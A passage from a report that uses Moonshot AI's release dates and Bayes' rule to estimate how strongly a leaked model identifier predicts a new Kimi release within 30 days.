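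The remedy is to record every name when it appears, set a deadline, and count the results afterwards, including the failures. A script like Ben Taleb Jr.'s could keep such a list automatically. Someone could also compile one by going through all the old posts of one person who often finds these names, such as Blaho, rather than only the posts that became famous.

### How much an identifier raises the chance of a release

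Companies release models often, so even a complete list would need to be compared with the usual rate of releases. If Moonshot was likely to release something in October anyway, a correct forecast based on kimi-k3-1 is weaker evidence that identifiers predict releases. The estimates below are this report's own calculations from Moonshot's release dates.

Moonshot made seven releases from K2 to K3. ChinaZ dates K2's release to 11 July 2025. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* covers the third release, The Star's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model ahead of DeepSeek release* covers the fourth, and Backlist's *Kimi-K2.7-Code open-sourced with SGLang day-zero support* covers the sixth.

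| Release | Date |
|---|---|
| K2 | 11 July 2025 |
| K2-0905 | 5 September 2025 |
| K2 Thinking | November 2025 |
| K2.5 | 27 January 2026 |
| K2.6 | 20 April 2026 |
| K2.7-Code | Between K2.6 and K3 |
| K3 | 16 July 2026 |

The first and last releases were 370 days apart, with six intervals between them, so the average interval was about 62 days.

Now suppose that releases come at random at this rate, so that a release is equally likely on every day, however long ago the last one was. The expected number of releases in 30 days is 30/62, or about 0.48. The chance of at least one is then:

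1 − e^(−30/62) ≈ 0.38

So an outsider who had heard no rumours could have put the chance of a new Moonshot model in any 30-day period at 38%.

Bayes' rule shows how much a new identifier should change this figure. What matters is how much more likely such a find is when a release is near than when it is not. Assume that it is four times as likely. Out of 100 periods of 30 days, 38 contain a release and 62 do not. If developers find a new identifier at the start of 40% of the periods with a release and 10% of the others, they make about 15.2 finds before a release and 6.2 false alarms. The chance of a release after a find is therefore:

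15.2 / (15.2 + 6.2) ≈ 0.71

The 40% and 10% are only examples. Any two percentages with a ratio of four give the same answer, because only the ratio matters.

The factor of four is an assumption, and nobody can calculate it from a handful of famous leaks. The table shows the result for other factors. In its last column, only K2, K2.5, K2.6 and K3 count as releases. They came out about 123 days apart on average.

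| How many times likelier a find is before a release | Chance of any of the seven kinds of release | Chance of a release under the stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| No find | 38% | 22% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% |
| 4 | 71% | 52% |
| 10 | 86% | 73% |

The definition of a release matters about as much as the factor. After a find with a factor of four, a customer who wanted any new Moonshot model could be fairly confident of getting one within 30 days, but a customer waiting for a new general model had only about an even chance.

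The factor depends on when and why a company's engineers enter new names. If they usually enter a name in the last weeks before a launch, a new name is a strong sign of a launch soon, and the factor is high. If they enter names three months ahead, or often create test entries that don't lead to a launch, a new name is weak evidence of a launch in the next 30 days, and the factor may be close to 1.

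A second sign adds less to the estimate if it is not independent of the first. If the strings of 23 September and the identifier of 28 September each had a factor of four and were independent, the combined factor would be 16 and the chance would rise to about 91%. But the first report may have prompted developers to look for the second name, and one decision at Moonshot could have produced both entries. The combined factor would then be between 4 and 16.

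The assumption of random timing is also rough. Moonshot's releases were fairly evenly spaced, with 56 days between K2 and K2-0905 and 83 between K2.5 and K2.6. By 28 September, 74 days had passed since K3, so the chance of another release may have been higher than 38% even without a leak. But Moonshot had released K2.8 Preview only 17 days earlier, which could have made another release less urgent. Competition also affects timing. The Star described K2.5 as part of a rush by Chinese companies to release models before DeepSeek did.

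K3.1 Pro was released within the 30 days, but one result is not enough to judge whether the factor of four was right, because a release in that period was quite possible at either probability, 38% or 71%.
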